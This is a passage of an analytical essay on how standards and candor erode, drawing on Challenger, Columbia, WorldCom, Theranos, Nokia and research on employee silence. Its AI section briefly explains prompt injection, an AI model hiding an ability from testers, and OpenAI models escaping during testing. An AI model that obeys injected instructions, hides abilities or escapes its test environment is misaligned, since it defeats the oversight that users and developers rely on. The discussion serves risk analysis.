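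The people who handled the joint day to day set the work group's norms. They came to agree on what burned the rings and how much burning was tolerable, and every accepted flight became a precedent. People who later objected had helped set those precedents. Boisjoly, one of them, testified that one set of test results had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly" under normal conditions.

The culture of production was the wider set of beliefs that made this seem like ordinary engineering. Engineers expect new machines to have problems, and they expect to work within budgets and deadlines. NASA had chosen Thiokol largely for its low cost, and politicians wanted frequent flights. People in this culture also expected arguments to be backed by numbers, so they gave Boisjoly's reading of some black soot little weight against even a poor calculation.

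Structural secrecy explains why people higher up did not intervene. The 18 pages condensed into one chart are a clear example, since a summary for busy executives has to leave something out. Aldrich described another case, in which projects had to report anomalies to his office, but the booster project stopped reporting erosion once it no longer treated erosion as an anomaly.

If Vaughan is right, candor can begin to decay without any leader misleading anyone, and directors can still end up deciding without the facts. Her account also implies that punishment is a weak remedy, because it can't deter people who think they are following the rules. Her *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) cites Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, only two of which showed a careful weighing of costs and benefits.

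The managers followed most of the rules, but not all of them. NASA required managers to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and the commission found that Marshall had not reported this one. Her finding is sometimes overstated, as in Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of the book that says no rules were broken.

### McDonald's case for blame

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, blamed pressure and concealment. He testified that while his colleagues in Utah conferred, he argued to the NASA managers beside him that the booster had never qualified to fly below 40°F. Mulloy answered that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel. McDonald called this argument "asinine" because tons of fuel stay warm for hours in any weather. McDonald also said he would not want to explain this launch to a board of inquiry.

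The commission agreed with him about the pressure. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to please a major customer. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him.

There is less evidence of concealment. Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the O-ring concern and that it was in the readiness reviews. The commission found that the reviews for Challenger's last flight did not mention it, and called the contradiction disturbing. It also criticized Marshall's habit of keeping serious problems in-house, which may have come from a wish to conceal them or from the center's pride in solving its own problems.

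McDonald's role was more complicated than his testimony alone suggests. Mulloy and Hardy both recalled that his only comment on the call before the break was that the second ring would be in position to seal, which favored launching. In December he had also signed the letter asking NASA to close the O-ring problem. This doesn't mean he was wrong about the pressure, but it fits Vaughan's account of a group that had grown used to the fault.

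Vaughan's theory explains the years of drift better than McDonald's account does, because too many people signed too many documents for a plot to be likely. McDonald's account better explains the last evening, when a recommendation was reversed within half an hour on very little new evidence. A company could have both problems if its standards slip without anyone being dishonest and pressure then silences the people who finally object.

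### Columbia and the lessons NASA lost

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning from orbit, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) recounts a history much like that of the O-rings. The design rules allowed no debris to come off the critical part of the tank, but on the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the heat shield, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Cameras caught foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions that have pictures.

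As shuttles kept landing safely, staff came to treat foam damage as a repair job between flights. They called foam loss "in-family", NASA's label for a problem previously seen, analyzed and understood, although nobody could fully explain why the foam came off. After a large piece came off in 1983, NASA repaired the tiles and closed the matter without dealing with the cause. Aldrich even described foam damage to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well the program managed risk. After another loss in 1992, one office called the damage an accepted risk, while another said it was not a safety issue. In October 2002 a chunk of foam hit a booster, and the flights continued.

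While Columbia was in orbit, NASA staff made three separate requests for images of the wing, but NASA never obtained any. The board also counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to Spaceflight Now, which published this part of the findings. Managers believed that foam could not seriously damage the shuttle, and that nobody could help the crew if it had. The board disagreed with the second belief and worked out a rescue and a repair that might have saved them. People who think bad news would be useless have little reason to look for it, and studies of why staff keep quiet also find that some think speaking up is futile.

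After losing Challenger in 1986, NASA redesigned the booster joint and created a safety office at headquarters, but did not give that office the direct authority the Rogers Commission had recommended. In the decade before Columbia, the shuttle budget lost 40% of its purchasing power, and NASA handed some safety oversight to contractors. The Columbia board judged that by 2003 the old lack of concern about deviations had returned, along with a silent safety program and schedule pressure. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick quotes the board's warning that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone would not keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

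The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) applies the term "normalization of deviance" to both accidents. This supports Vaughan less than it seems to, because she took part in the inquiry by invitation, according to Columbia Magazine.

### What an inquiry can't count

Inquiries like these are very good at establishing the order of events and who knew what before a decision, because investigators can compel or persuade people to hand over dated documents. But they begin only after a disaster and work backward, so they can't show how often the same drift ends harmlessly.

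Hindsight can also create false patterns. Five of the seven known cases of foam loss from one part of the tank happened on Columbia, and the Columbia board was ready to fault NASA for missing the trend. Then it noticed that Columbia had carried a camera able to record such losses more often than most other shuttles, so its losses were more likely to be known.

Feynman found a partial way around this by examining parts of the shuttle that had worked. The main engines performed perfectly on Challenger's last flight, but he saw the same loosening of standards in how officials had certified them. The original rule let a part fly for half as long as two test samples had run without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, officials set the limit at the running time of the earliest crack then known. They later argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke, and no blade had broken.

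Feynman saw no sign of slipping standards in the shuttle's flight software, though he noted that managers had recently suggested cutting back on its tests. A separate group tested the software as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found at that stage as serious. The software group worked for the same agency, under the same budget and launch schedule, as the people who accepted burned seals. Three parts of one spacecraft are a small sample, but they suggest that lowering standards often does no visible harm, and that an independent tester can keep standards from falling.

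### Does the idea fit AI products?

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to products built on language models. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes the core of his essay. These products let a model take consequential actions, even though its output is unreliable and an attacker may have influenced it. An attacker can do this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model reads and then follows. Rehberger argues that because the model's actions usually turn out well, companies relax or drop human checks and "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

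He criticizes the same reasoning Feynman did, and that reasoning is worse when attackers are involved. Unlike an O-ring, a thief can choose when to act, and may leave a product alone until it has access to bank accounts. Millions of uneventful uses show how often a model makes ordinary mistakes, which is far more than 24 launches could show about a booster, but they are weak evidence of what will happen when someone skilled attacks it.

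The analogy is loose in other ways. NASA had a written standard and gradually stopped noticing that it was departing from it. The passages Willison quotes mention no comparable standard for AI products, only an assumption of reliability that was never sound. According to daily.dev's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a summary of the essay, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledge such weaknesses, and competition pushes companies to release the products anyway. A company that publishes a warning and sells the product knows the risk it is taking. It is more like the calculating manager Vaughan expected to find at NASA than the rule-following one she found. Taking that risk may also be reasonable if customers understand the warning and can limit what the software can access.

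Software errors are also easier to fix. NASA needed 32 months to fly again after Challenger, while a developer can sometimes change a product overnight, though the change won't restore a database that an AI agent has already deleted.

OpenAI's handling of its escaped models is a closer match in one respect, because the company patched the crashed server and continued testing, much as NASA replaced tiles without fixing the foam. But a single episode can't show that a standard has loosened over time. Outsiders would need to see how a developer's limits for the same danger changed, with the date of each change and the reason given at the time.

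## Corporate fraud records and the path from small misstatements to large ones

Company accounts let investigators measure a false statement in dollars and track its size from quarter to quarter, which they can't do with a false assurance about safety. Records of accounting scandals show that misstatements often grow. The growth has as much to do with arithmetic as with character, and many cases seem to have begun with someone who was too optimistic.

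### How optimism turns into fraud

For *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, Schrand and Zechman (2012) read every enforcement release on 49 companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, had accused of misstating their accounts. At 13 of the companies, the executives had mainly wanted to enrich themselves, and the SEC made at least one executive at each company give money back. Schrand and Zechman call these 13 cases frauds, and they include Enron, Adelphia, HealthSouth and Tyco. At most of the other 36, the executives wanted to meet a budget or a Wall Street forecast, or to keep the share price up before raising money.

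In those 36 cases, executives were misstating earnings on purpose by the time the SEC intervened. But Schrand and Zechman argue that the first misstatement may have been an honest judgment that turned out too optimistic, or a small exaggeration by someone who expected next year's profits to cover it.

A hypothetical example shows why a small exaggeration has to grow. A company has sales of $100 million every year but wants to report $110 million, so it counts $10 million of next year's sales early. In the second year it has only $90 million left to report, so it has to count $20 million of the third year's sales early to reach $110 million again. In the third year it has to count $30 million early. The company overstates its annual sales by the same $10 million each time, but the amount it counts early has tripled by the third year. If it also wants to show 10% growth in the second year,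 it has to count $31 million early that year instead of $20 million.

The 36 cases fit this pattern. The median misstatement grew by 18% from the first year to the second and by another 26% in the third, although few cases lasted that long. In the 13 frauds, the median misstatement didn't grow steadily. Those companies started lying in a bad year, when their true income typically fell by more than 100%, and continued after business improved. The most notorious scandals are therefore poor examples of a slippery slope, because their executives seem to have started with large misstatements.

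Enforcement files don't show optimism directly, so Schrand and Zechman inferred it. They matched each of the 36 misreporting companies with another of similar size in the same industry. True income fell by a median of 38% at the misreporting companies and 31% at the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the misreporters probably hadn't just had worse luck. They were also hiring while their results worsened, which suggests that they expected a recovery.

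The evidence that their executives had unusually confident personalities is weaker. The executives received less performance-based pay, which some economic models associate with mild overconfidence, but their education and gender provided little evidence. In a separate sample of 92 software and hardware companies, executives with higher overconfidence scores were more likely to face SEC action, but only eight of the companies had faced it.

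If this account is right, the erosion of candor can start with a leader who believes what they say. An optimistic forecast and a dishonest one look the same until the forecast fails. The leader then has to admit the error or hide it, and hiding it takes a deliberate lie. The consequences of admitting a small error therefore matter a good deal. *Fraud Power Laws*, a paper on why some frauds become enormous, concludes that ignoring very small frauds can prevent large ones, provided the punishments are steep enough. One possible reason is that a manager who can quietly correct a small misstatement has less need to cover it with a bigger one.

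### Hidden frauds and good times

Schrand and Zechman could study only companies that the SEC had pursued. In an interview with Fortune (2023), the economist Luigi Zingales described this problem as observing only "the crimes that are caught". He and two colleagues found a way to estimate how much fraud goes undetected.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that had approved Enron's accounts, to study hidden fraud. After Andersen failed in 2002, its former clients came under much closer scrutiny than other companies. The paper compares the two groups by counting frauds that started before November 30, 2001 and came to light afterward. If both groups had been equally dishonest, the extra frauds exposed at Andersen's former clients would normally have stayed hidden.

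"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" estimates that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that in an average year 10% of large public companies are committing securities fraud, with a plausible range of 7% to 14%. The estimates are based on former clients of Arthur Andersen, which came under added scrutiny after the auditing firm collapsed in 2002. That scrutiny probably missed some frauds too, so the hidden share could be even larger. The 10% figure would be too high if Andersen had attracted unusually dishonest clients.

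*Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions* (Wang, Winton and Yu, 2010) found that companies selling shares to the public for the first time were more likely to commit fraud as investors grew more optimistic about their industry, but less likely when investors were extremely optimistic. An earlier theory, in *Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007), predicts a similar pattern, with fraud peaking toward the end of a boom and coming to light in the bust that follows. Optimistic investors check companies less carefully. At the very top of a boom, they may fund almost any company, so a company would gain little by lying to them.

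Tracy Wang, one of the researchers, concludes in the Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism* that the time to look for fraud is "during boom times, rather than down times". This advice is useful for an industry as popular with investors as AI, but the study measured investors' hopes for an industry, not staff growth, so it doesn't show that hiring quickly makes a company less honest. It also points to investor monitoring and short-term executive pay as the causes, neither of which requires employees to copy their leaders.

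### WorldCom's missing billions

WorldCom, a telephone company based in Clinton, Mississippi, was an Andersen client whose fraud came to light in June 2002. Its employees had made more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries over about three years. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003) reconstructed how they did it in *Report of Investigation*. The three had just joined WorldCom's board, which asked them to investigate. They had access to millions of pages of documents but could not interview Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive; Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer; or David Myers, the controller, so the report lacks those men's side.

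WorldCom had grown by buying other companies with its own stock, including MCI, whose revenue was more than two and a half times WorldCom's. In early 2000, WorldCom had to abandon its next big merger because regulators objected. Demand in the industry then weakened, but Ebbers kept promising investors double-digit growth.

WorldCom's largest expense was line costs, the fees it paid other networks to carry its customers' calls. Investors watched these costs as a share of revenue, which WorldCom kept reporting as about 42% when the true figure was usually above 50%. In 1999 and 2000 its accountants closed the gap by drawing on reserves, sums set aside in its books for bills it expected to receive. When the reserves ran low, they recorded line costs as equipment purchases. This let WorldCom spread the expense over many years when it should have counted it at once.

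The committee calculated how much WorldCom improperly took off its line costs in each quarter, in millions of dollars:

| Year | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | −41 | 103 | 140 | 396 |
| 2000 | 493 | 683 | 832 | 862 |
| 2001 | 771 | 606 | 744 | 942 |
| 2002 | 798 | | | |

The minus sign marks a quarter in which WorldCom overstated its costs, adding to a reserve that it used up three months later. The amounts grew more than eightfold from the second quarter of 1999 to the end of 2000, then rose and fell. The committee found that the only consistent result of the equipment entries was the 42% figure, so the size of each lie depended mostly on how far the business had fallen short.

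The justifications weakened more steadily than the amounts grew. In October 1999 the director who handled bills from foreign phone companies released $31 million from his reserves because he believed rate changes in India and Mexico had left them too large. One quarter later, Myers asked the same group for about $300 million and said the company was announcing its results the next day. The only support on file for $239 million of that was a Post-it note with the number written on it. By April 2000 the group was being asked for $370 million, and the director thought there was not even an arguable case for it.

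In July 2000, a WorldCom manager suggested treating the cost of unused network capacity as an asset. David Myers, the controller, and Buddy Yates, the director of general accounting, correctly told him that accounting rules didn't support this. Nine months later, they helped record the cost that way, apparently because Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, had decided on it. The rules hadn't changed, so their standard had clearly eroded.

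In the spring of 2002, Yates received a spending report that omitted the latest false entry and emailed Myers, "Where do I sign my confession?" This was a different kind of erosion from the one Vaughan found at NASA, where people thought they were following the rules.

### What the accountants heard and why they stayed

When the executive in charge of accounting for international calls questioned the withdrawals, Sullivan always told him that WorldCom had enough reserves as a whole. Sullivan claimed to have an analysis that proved this, but the executive never received it and the committee never found one. His answer was hard to dispute because only a few people at the top could see the whole company's books. Employees described WorldCom as a set of silos in which each group knew only its own costs.

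The people who recorded the entries were told even less. Troy Normand, a director in general accounting, told the manager who recorded the first equipment entry that they were "parking" the costs until they decided where to put them. She had no concerns at the time because she often recorded sums of $500 million to $1 billion without detailed support. The entries were called "prepaid capacity", which sounded enough like a real asset to discourage questions.

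Betty Vinson, who also worked in general accounting, made many of the most important entries. The committee could ask her and Normand only about accounting procedures, so its report doesn't give their reasons for going along. Other employees said they were afraid of losing their jobs, especially in Mississippi, where few employers paid as well. Sanjeev Sethi, who managed reports on capital spending, worried about his immigration status. Some trusted Sullivan, who had won a national award for finance chiefs, and assumed he had found a loophole. Many thought their job was just to enter numbers.

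They also had no obvious place to report concerns. Under company policy, they were supposed to contact their manager, human resources or the lawyers. But the managers had often asked for the entries themselves, and most of the lawyers had come from MCI and worked in Washington. Human resources received two complaints of unethical accounting and acted on neither, and both employees who complained left soon afterward.

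A surprising number of WorldCom employees refused anyway. One director declined to record the $370 million withdrawal and wouldn't reveal the account number. Vinson got it from a junior analyst in his group, after telling the analyst that she had spoken to the director. When the finance chief of an internet subsidiary rejected a $50 million entry, Myers threatened to fly to Washington and make it himself, and Vinson then recorded it from headquarters. By early 2002 nobody in the group that tracked the company's property would record the latest entry, for $818 million, and Vinson recorded it two weeks later.

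The group responsible for domestic line costs did successfully refuse at the end of 2000, when it said it had no reserves to spare and two senior executives backed it up. Neither executive seems to have asked why headquarters kept making such requests. The next quarter, Myers and Yates stopped asking that group for reserves and turned to the equipment entries, which were much harder to defend. Refusing to falsify one group's accounts may not make the company's accounts any more accurate.

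WorldCom strongly supports the last two links in the claim about candor. Staff kept quiet because they expected to suffer for speaking up, and the board approved false results without knowing they were false. In September 2001, managers retroactively cut that year's line-cost budget by $2.7 billion, which hid a discrepancy that a director might have noticed. The directors made the concealment easier by asking very little, and their audit committee met for as little as three to five hours a year.

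The evidence that dishonesty at WorldCom spread by imitation is weaker. Most employees obeyed orders they disliked rather than copying a boss. The domestic group had been hoarding reserves to smooth its results since before WorldCom bought MCI, and the idea of recording costs as assets came from a manager well below Sullivan, the chief financial officer. The committee nevertheless called Ebbers, the chief executive, the source of the culture that produced the fraud. He reportedly described a proposed code of conduct as a "colossal waste of time". The committee had no direct evidence that he knew about the equipment entries, but Sullivan said he did, and a jury convicted Ebbers of fraud in 2005.

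WorldCom's growth made the fraud easier to hide. The company had hardly integrated the businesses it bought, and its accounting groups were scattered across several states. Much of this disorder was ordinary for a company that had expanded too fast, but Sullivan and Myers took advantage of it. For example, they stopped a report that showed their adjustments and restricted access to the main ledger.

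### How the internal auditors found the entries

WorldCom's internal auditors came close to finding the false entries in late 2001, during a review of capital spending. A chart they received showed $2.3 billion of spending under "Corporate", about a third of the company's total. An audit manager asked what it was for. The committee could not establish what answer he got, but the final audit report gave the figure as $174 million, which excluded "line costs" and other items, according to a footnote. The auditors were focusing on how the company ran its projects and left the accounts to Andersen. One employee also said the department had not wanted to dig in Sullivan's "backyard" because it reported to him.

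The internal auditors returned to the subject in May 2002, a month after Ebbers resigned. Sethi told them that "prepaid capacity" accounted for about $800 million a quarter and that he didn't understand it, though he knew much more than he said. Sullivan told Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, that the amounts were line costs, and asked her to postpone the audit until he had cleaned some things up. She continued the audit and told both board member Max Bobbitt and KPMG, the company's new auditor, what she was finding.

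Once one of Cooper's staff had access to the ledger, the entries were easy to spot because they were huge round numbers. On June 17 Cooper and a colleague went to Vinson, who said she had made an entry but didn't know what it was for. She sent them to Yates, who sent them to Myers. Myers admitted he had no support for the entries and said he wasn't going to create any. He said that once the entries had started, it was difficult to stop.

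WorldCom announced the fraud eight days later. To uncover it, the internal auditors had needed access to the raw records and a director who would listen. Before 2002 they had little access and little attention from directors. In July 2001 Myers had ordered a colleague to keep them out of the part of the ledger that showed headquarters' adjustments. Andersen's auditors repeatedly asked for access to the ledger and never got it.

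### What the directors of Theranos heard

A director of the blood-testing company Theranos received warnings, but they changed nothing. Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder, told investors that its device could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Juries convicted her and Ramesh Balwani, the company's president, of fraud in 2022, and a federal appeals court upheld both convictions in February 2025. Holmes's jury did not convict her on any of the charges of defrauding patients.

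Erika Cheung, who worked in the Theranos laboratory, testified at Holmes's trial that the device often failed quality checks and staff discarded some results as outliers so it would pass. She had raised the problem with Balwani. Her colleague Tyler Shultz emailed Holmes about the test failures in April 2014, received a scathing reply from Balwani and resigned. They also took their concerns to Shultz's grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on the board, but he continued to support Holmes. A director can be told the facts and still discount them because he trusts the chief executive more than two employees in their twenties.

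Theranos also staged its demonstrations. A former manager testified about software that hid the device's error messages from visitors. The company kept its teams apart and told them little about each other's work. Holmes testified that Theranos had not told business partners that it ran tests on modified machines from other manufacturers because the modifications were trade secrets. But a pharmacy chain deciding whether to offer the tests needed to know which machine ran them, so this secrecy went beyond what was needed to protect the modifications from competitors. Holmes's lawyers argued that she had believed in the technology and that failure is not a crime.

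### Nate and the hidden workers

Theranos sold a machine that couldn't do what its founder said. American authorities have accused Albert Saniger, the founder and former chief executive of the AI start-up Nate, of something similar. Nate made a shopping app that was supposed to complete online purchases automatically. According to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), he raised more than $42 million by making false statements about the company's use of AI between 2019 and 2022. Prosecutors allege that Nate relied on overseas contract workers to make the purchases by hand, Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports. The U.S. Department of Justice says the company later added simple bots, which worked alongside the contractors to complete purchases that customers thought AI was making.

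In April 2025, the SEC sued Saniger and prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, which each carry a maximum sentence of 20 years. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

If the allegations are true, the case shows how hard it can be to check claims about AI from the outside, since a customer gets the same pair of shoes whether software or a person fills in the order form. It is much weaker evidence about how candor erodes, because the alleged lie concerned what the product was, and the charges don't describe a small exaggeration that grew or employees who learned to lie from their boss. The claim was also easy to test for anyone who could see who was placing the orders.

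### Where the comparison with AI developers breaks down

Claims about the safety of an AI model are usually much harder to test than WorldCom's accounting claims were. When KPMG challenged the equipment entries, Sullivan argued that WorldCom should count the cost of unused capacity only when the capacity began to earn money. Some directors without accounting training found this reasonable. The accountants settled the matter in four days because a phone bill is an expense under written accounting rules, and KPMG and Andersen agreed on what the rules meant.

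No comparable rule defines when a model is safe enough to release, and OpenAI's framework leaves the question to judgment. A leader may therefore be able to overstate a model's safety without saying anything an outsider could prove false. But some statements about safety are as easy to check as an invoice, such as claims that testers ran an evaluation before release or that the legal department excused a model from review. Fraud cases are most useful as a guide to statements like these.

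Lies are also harder to hide in accounting, because a bookkeeper who removes a cost from one place has to put it somewhere else. When Sullivan's staff took $3.5 billion out of line costs, the same amount had to appear as equipment that nobody had bought, and the people who kept track of equipment noticed. A tester who leaves a bad result out of a summary doesn't have to make a matching false entry that a colleague could find.

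Accounting lies grow because a company that books next year's sales early will be short next year and will need a larger misstatement to hide the gap. Exaggerating how well a model resists misuse creates no such shortfall, so a company can repeat the same exaggeration for years without enlarging it. A false assurance about safety may therefore grow more slowly than a false profit.

Fraud records can also make small misstatements seem more likely to grow than they are. Suppose that 100 companies each exaggerate their profits a little. Eighty then have a good year and make up the difference, while 20 have a bad year and lie more. If regulators catch half of those 20 and none of the others, every case on record will show a small misstatement that grew, even though four out of five did not. Schrand and Zechman's cases probably contain some of this bias, because larger misstatements are easier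 to detect.

Nobody has even a rough count of hidden cases among AI developers. Dyck and his colleagues could estimate the number for corporate fraud because Andersen's collapse suddenly exposed many companies to closer inspection, and because investigators could compare the companies' accounts with rules agreed on beforehand.

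## Surveys of employee silence and whistleblowing

When researchers ask employees whether they have kept quiet about a problem at work, most say they have. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as consulting, finance and advertising. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise something important with a boss. Because silence seems to be common almost everywhere, it is weak evidence on its own that a company's leaders are dishonest.

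### What people keep quiet about and why

The interviewees most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%) and about problems with how the organization worked (35%). Only 20% mentioned ethics or fairness. A man at a nonprofit said that when there were holes in the research, "we generally don't say anything to the directors of the projects." Doubts about an AI model's test results could easily go unreported in the same way, without anyone planning a cover-up.

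People could give more than one reason for their silence. These were their main worries:

| Worry about speaking up | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Getting a reputation as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| Damaging a working relationship | 27.5% |
| Making no difference | 25% |
| Losing a job or promotion, or other punishment | 22.5% |
| Hurting or embarrassing someone else | 20% |

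The counts in the table fall from twelve to eight, with only one person separating each row from the next, so the order means very little. But punishment was clearly only one of several worries, and many people feared something milder, such as losing the goodwill of a colleague they relied on.

The sample was also unusual. The interviewees were part-time business students at one university who volunteered after hearing what the study was about, with a chance to win a restaurant voucher. Older studies that Milliken and colleagues cite suggest, though not consistently, that people filter bad news most when they want a promotion and distrust their boss. Business students probably want promotions more than most people do, so 85% may be too high for the average workplace.

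Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 believed that their colleagues knew about the same problem and felt just as uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned to be careful by watching what happened to others. Morrison and Milliken's *Organizational silence* (2000) had already proposed a theory of how silence spreads throughout an organization, but did not test it with new data. *Sounds of Silence*, their version for general readers, traces the problem to managers who dread criticism from subordinates and think disagreement is unhealthy. These managers react badly to bad news, and when employees stop bringing it, they may take the silence for agreement.

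Employees can also overestimate the danger of speaking up. If someone objects to a plan and soon misses a promotion for an unrelated reason, colleagues may blame the objection. A company can get a reputation for retaliation this way even if it has never retaliated against anyone.

The theory makes mixed predictions about fast-growing companies. It predicts more silence where there are many levels of management and where top managers come from outside, both of which are common in companies that grow quickly. But it also predicts that employees who have worked together for a long time will agree more firmly that speaking up is dangerous, and a company full of newcomers may not have had time to form that belief.

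Some employees hold back simply because speaking up seems improper. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, began with interviews at a large corporation, where people hesitated to offer even suggestions that would help the company. They then used surveys to find out whether the same beliefs existed elsewhere. *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blog post about the research, lists five unspoken rules:

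- The boss probably had a hand in whatever you are criticizing and will take it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

These beliefs helped explain silence that other known causes did not explain. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the researchers as saying that "a sense of inappropriateness" sometimes holds people back more than fear does.

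The rule that employees need solid data before speaking up is probably the most dangerous one for AI safety, because early signs of trouble rarely come with solid data. The engineer Roger Boisjoly faced the same demand the night before Challenger's launch, when he couldn't quantify the danger. A tester who waits for proof that a model is hiding an ability may get it only after the release.

### Fear and futility

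A manager who hears no complaints can't tell whether employees are afraid to speak or think it would be futile, but the two problems need different remedies. Protection from retaliation may persuade a frightened employee to speak, but it won't help one who expects nothing to change. That employee needs to see that somebody acted on the last warning, and an anonymous hotline that nobody answers could make them more cynical.

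Surveys don't separate futility from fear very well as reasons for silence. *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*, a summary of a Harvard Business Review article, reports that 42% of respondents admitted to withholding information, mainly because they had little to gain (futility) or something to lose (fear) by speaking up. Many people presumably feel some of each. They may also find it easier to tell an interviewer "why bother" than to admit to being scared.

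An immediate boss can affect whether employees speak up. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, including one of healthcare workers. People who felt they had little power tended to keep quiet, but significantly less so if they thought their supervisor was open to input. If that holds in AI companies, a good manager may be able to keep a team talking under a chief executive who doesn't want to listen, though the manager would still have to pass on what the team said.

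### How Nokia's managers misled each other

At the end of 2007, Nokia made about half of all smartphones sold worldwide. By 2010 its share had fallen to about a third, and it still had no strong competitor to Apple's iPhone. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) bases its explanation on 76 interviews with Nokia's top managers, middle managers and engineers, as well as outside experts. Vuori and Huy conclude that top managers were afraid of competitors and shareholders, while middle managers were afraid of top managers and each other.

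Nokia's leaders knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch, and the chief executive raised touch screens at every executive meeting. But they were wrong about what their own engineers could deliver. Middle managers promised things they privately thought impossible, faked progress in demonstrations and hid bad user-test results. One executive vice president thought a touch-screen phone was almost ready when it was far behind schedule.

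Some warnings did reach top managers. A leader in one software group recalled telling them about a delay of at least six months and being told that the team would just have to run faster. Another manager said that when he refused to make unrealistic promises, someone else always agreed to make them, and he lost some of his responsibilities. Top managers admitted favoring new people with a can-do attitude.

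That last detail suggests that falsehood can also spread without the imitation seen in laboratory games. If leaders keep promoting people who give them cheerful forecasts, the company will fill up with optimists and flatterers even if nobody learns to lie from colleagues. The leaders may be acting in good faith, mistaking caution for a bad attitude.

Nokia's leaders were not fully honest, however. One told Vuori and Huy that he couldn't publicly admit the weakness of Symbian, the company's main smartphone software, because sales would suffer. In public, executives played down Apple and Google. Many middle managers were therefore not very worried about competitors, and some dismissed the iPhone as a bad phone because it lacked a fast 3G connection. They had little reason to risk an argument with a boss over a threat that seemed minor. The leaders' misleading statements helped cause the silence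 below them, which roughly fits the claim about candor, but they did this by hiding the urgency rather than by setting a bad example.

The interviews took place after Nokia had lost, and failure can affect how people remember events. Vuori and Huy tried to limit this by asking people at several levels about the same events. They also collected documents from the time, including personal notes from 2005 to 2007 that mention fear. They showed their model to 23 interviewees, and 21 agreed with it. They then sent a summary to 331 managers and received 37 written replies, 34 of which agreed.

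Those 37 replies came from only 11% of the managers contacted, and people who had misled their bosses might rather blame fear than ambition. Nokia also had technical problems that less fearful managers might not have solved, such as an aging operating system and a top management team with no software engineers. Measuring how much fear mattered would require comparing Nokia with a phone company that succeeded even though its managers were equally afraid.

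### How many warnings survive five managers

The managers in the earlier example, who pass on nine warnings out of ten, may be unusually reliable. If managers pass on only eight out of ten, 64% of warnings get through two layers of management (0.8 × 0.8) and about 33% get through five (0.8⁵).

This assumes that all managers are equally likely to pass on a warning and that each decides independently. It also assumes that a warning has only one route, arrives whole or not at all, and is never sent again. Changing these assumptions can change the answer a lot. If an employee sends the same warning up two separate chains of five managers, it has a 55% chance of getting through at least once. The answer also changes if managers in the same company behave alike. If every manager in four companies out of five passes on everything, and nobody in the fifth passes on anything, the average manager still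 passes on 80% of warnings, but 80% now reach the top regardless of the number of layers.

Managers can fairly reply that filtering employees' concerns is part of their job. If 5,000 employees each raised one concern a month and nobody filtered them, the chief executive would receive about 240 every working day, which is far too many. Filtering should be judged by which concerns get through, and good filtering can work surprisingly well.

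Suppose 50 of the 5,000 concerns are serious, and each manager passes on 95% of the serious ones and 30% of the rest. After five layers, about 39 serious concerns and 12 minor ones reach the chief executive. If managers instead pass on only half of the serious concerns because they are embarrassing, only one or two will arrive. A tall hierarchy is therefore much more dangerous if people filter by how unwelcome the news is. The research on silence gives some reason to think they do, since most of the subjects people avoided were bad news for someone above them.

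None of these probabilities comes from a real company. A developer could estimate its own by taking old test reports that raised serious doubts and checking how many of those doubts appeared in the summaries at each level above.

### Who reports wrongdoing and what it costs them

Employees who speak up expose a good deal of wrongdoing. In a 2010 paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee claimed that they lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

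Financial rewards may make more employees willing to risk exposing fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare fraud may also be easier for employees to spot, so the reward might not explain the whole gap.

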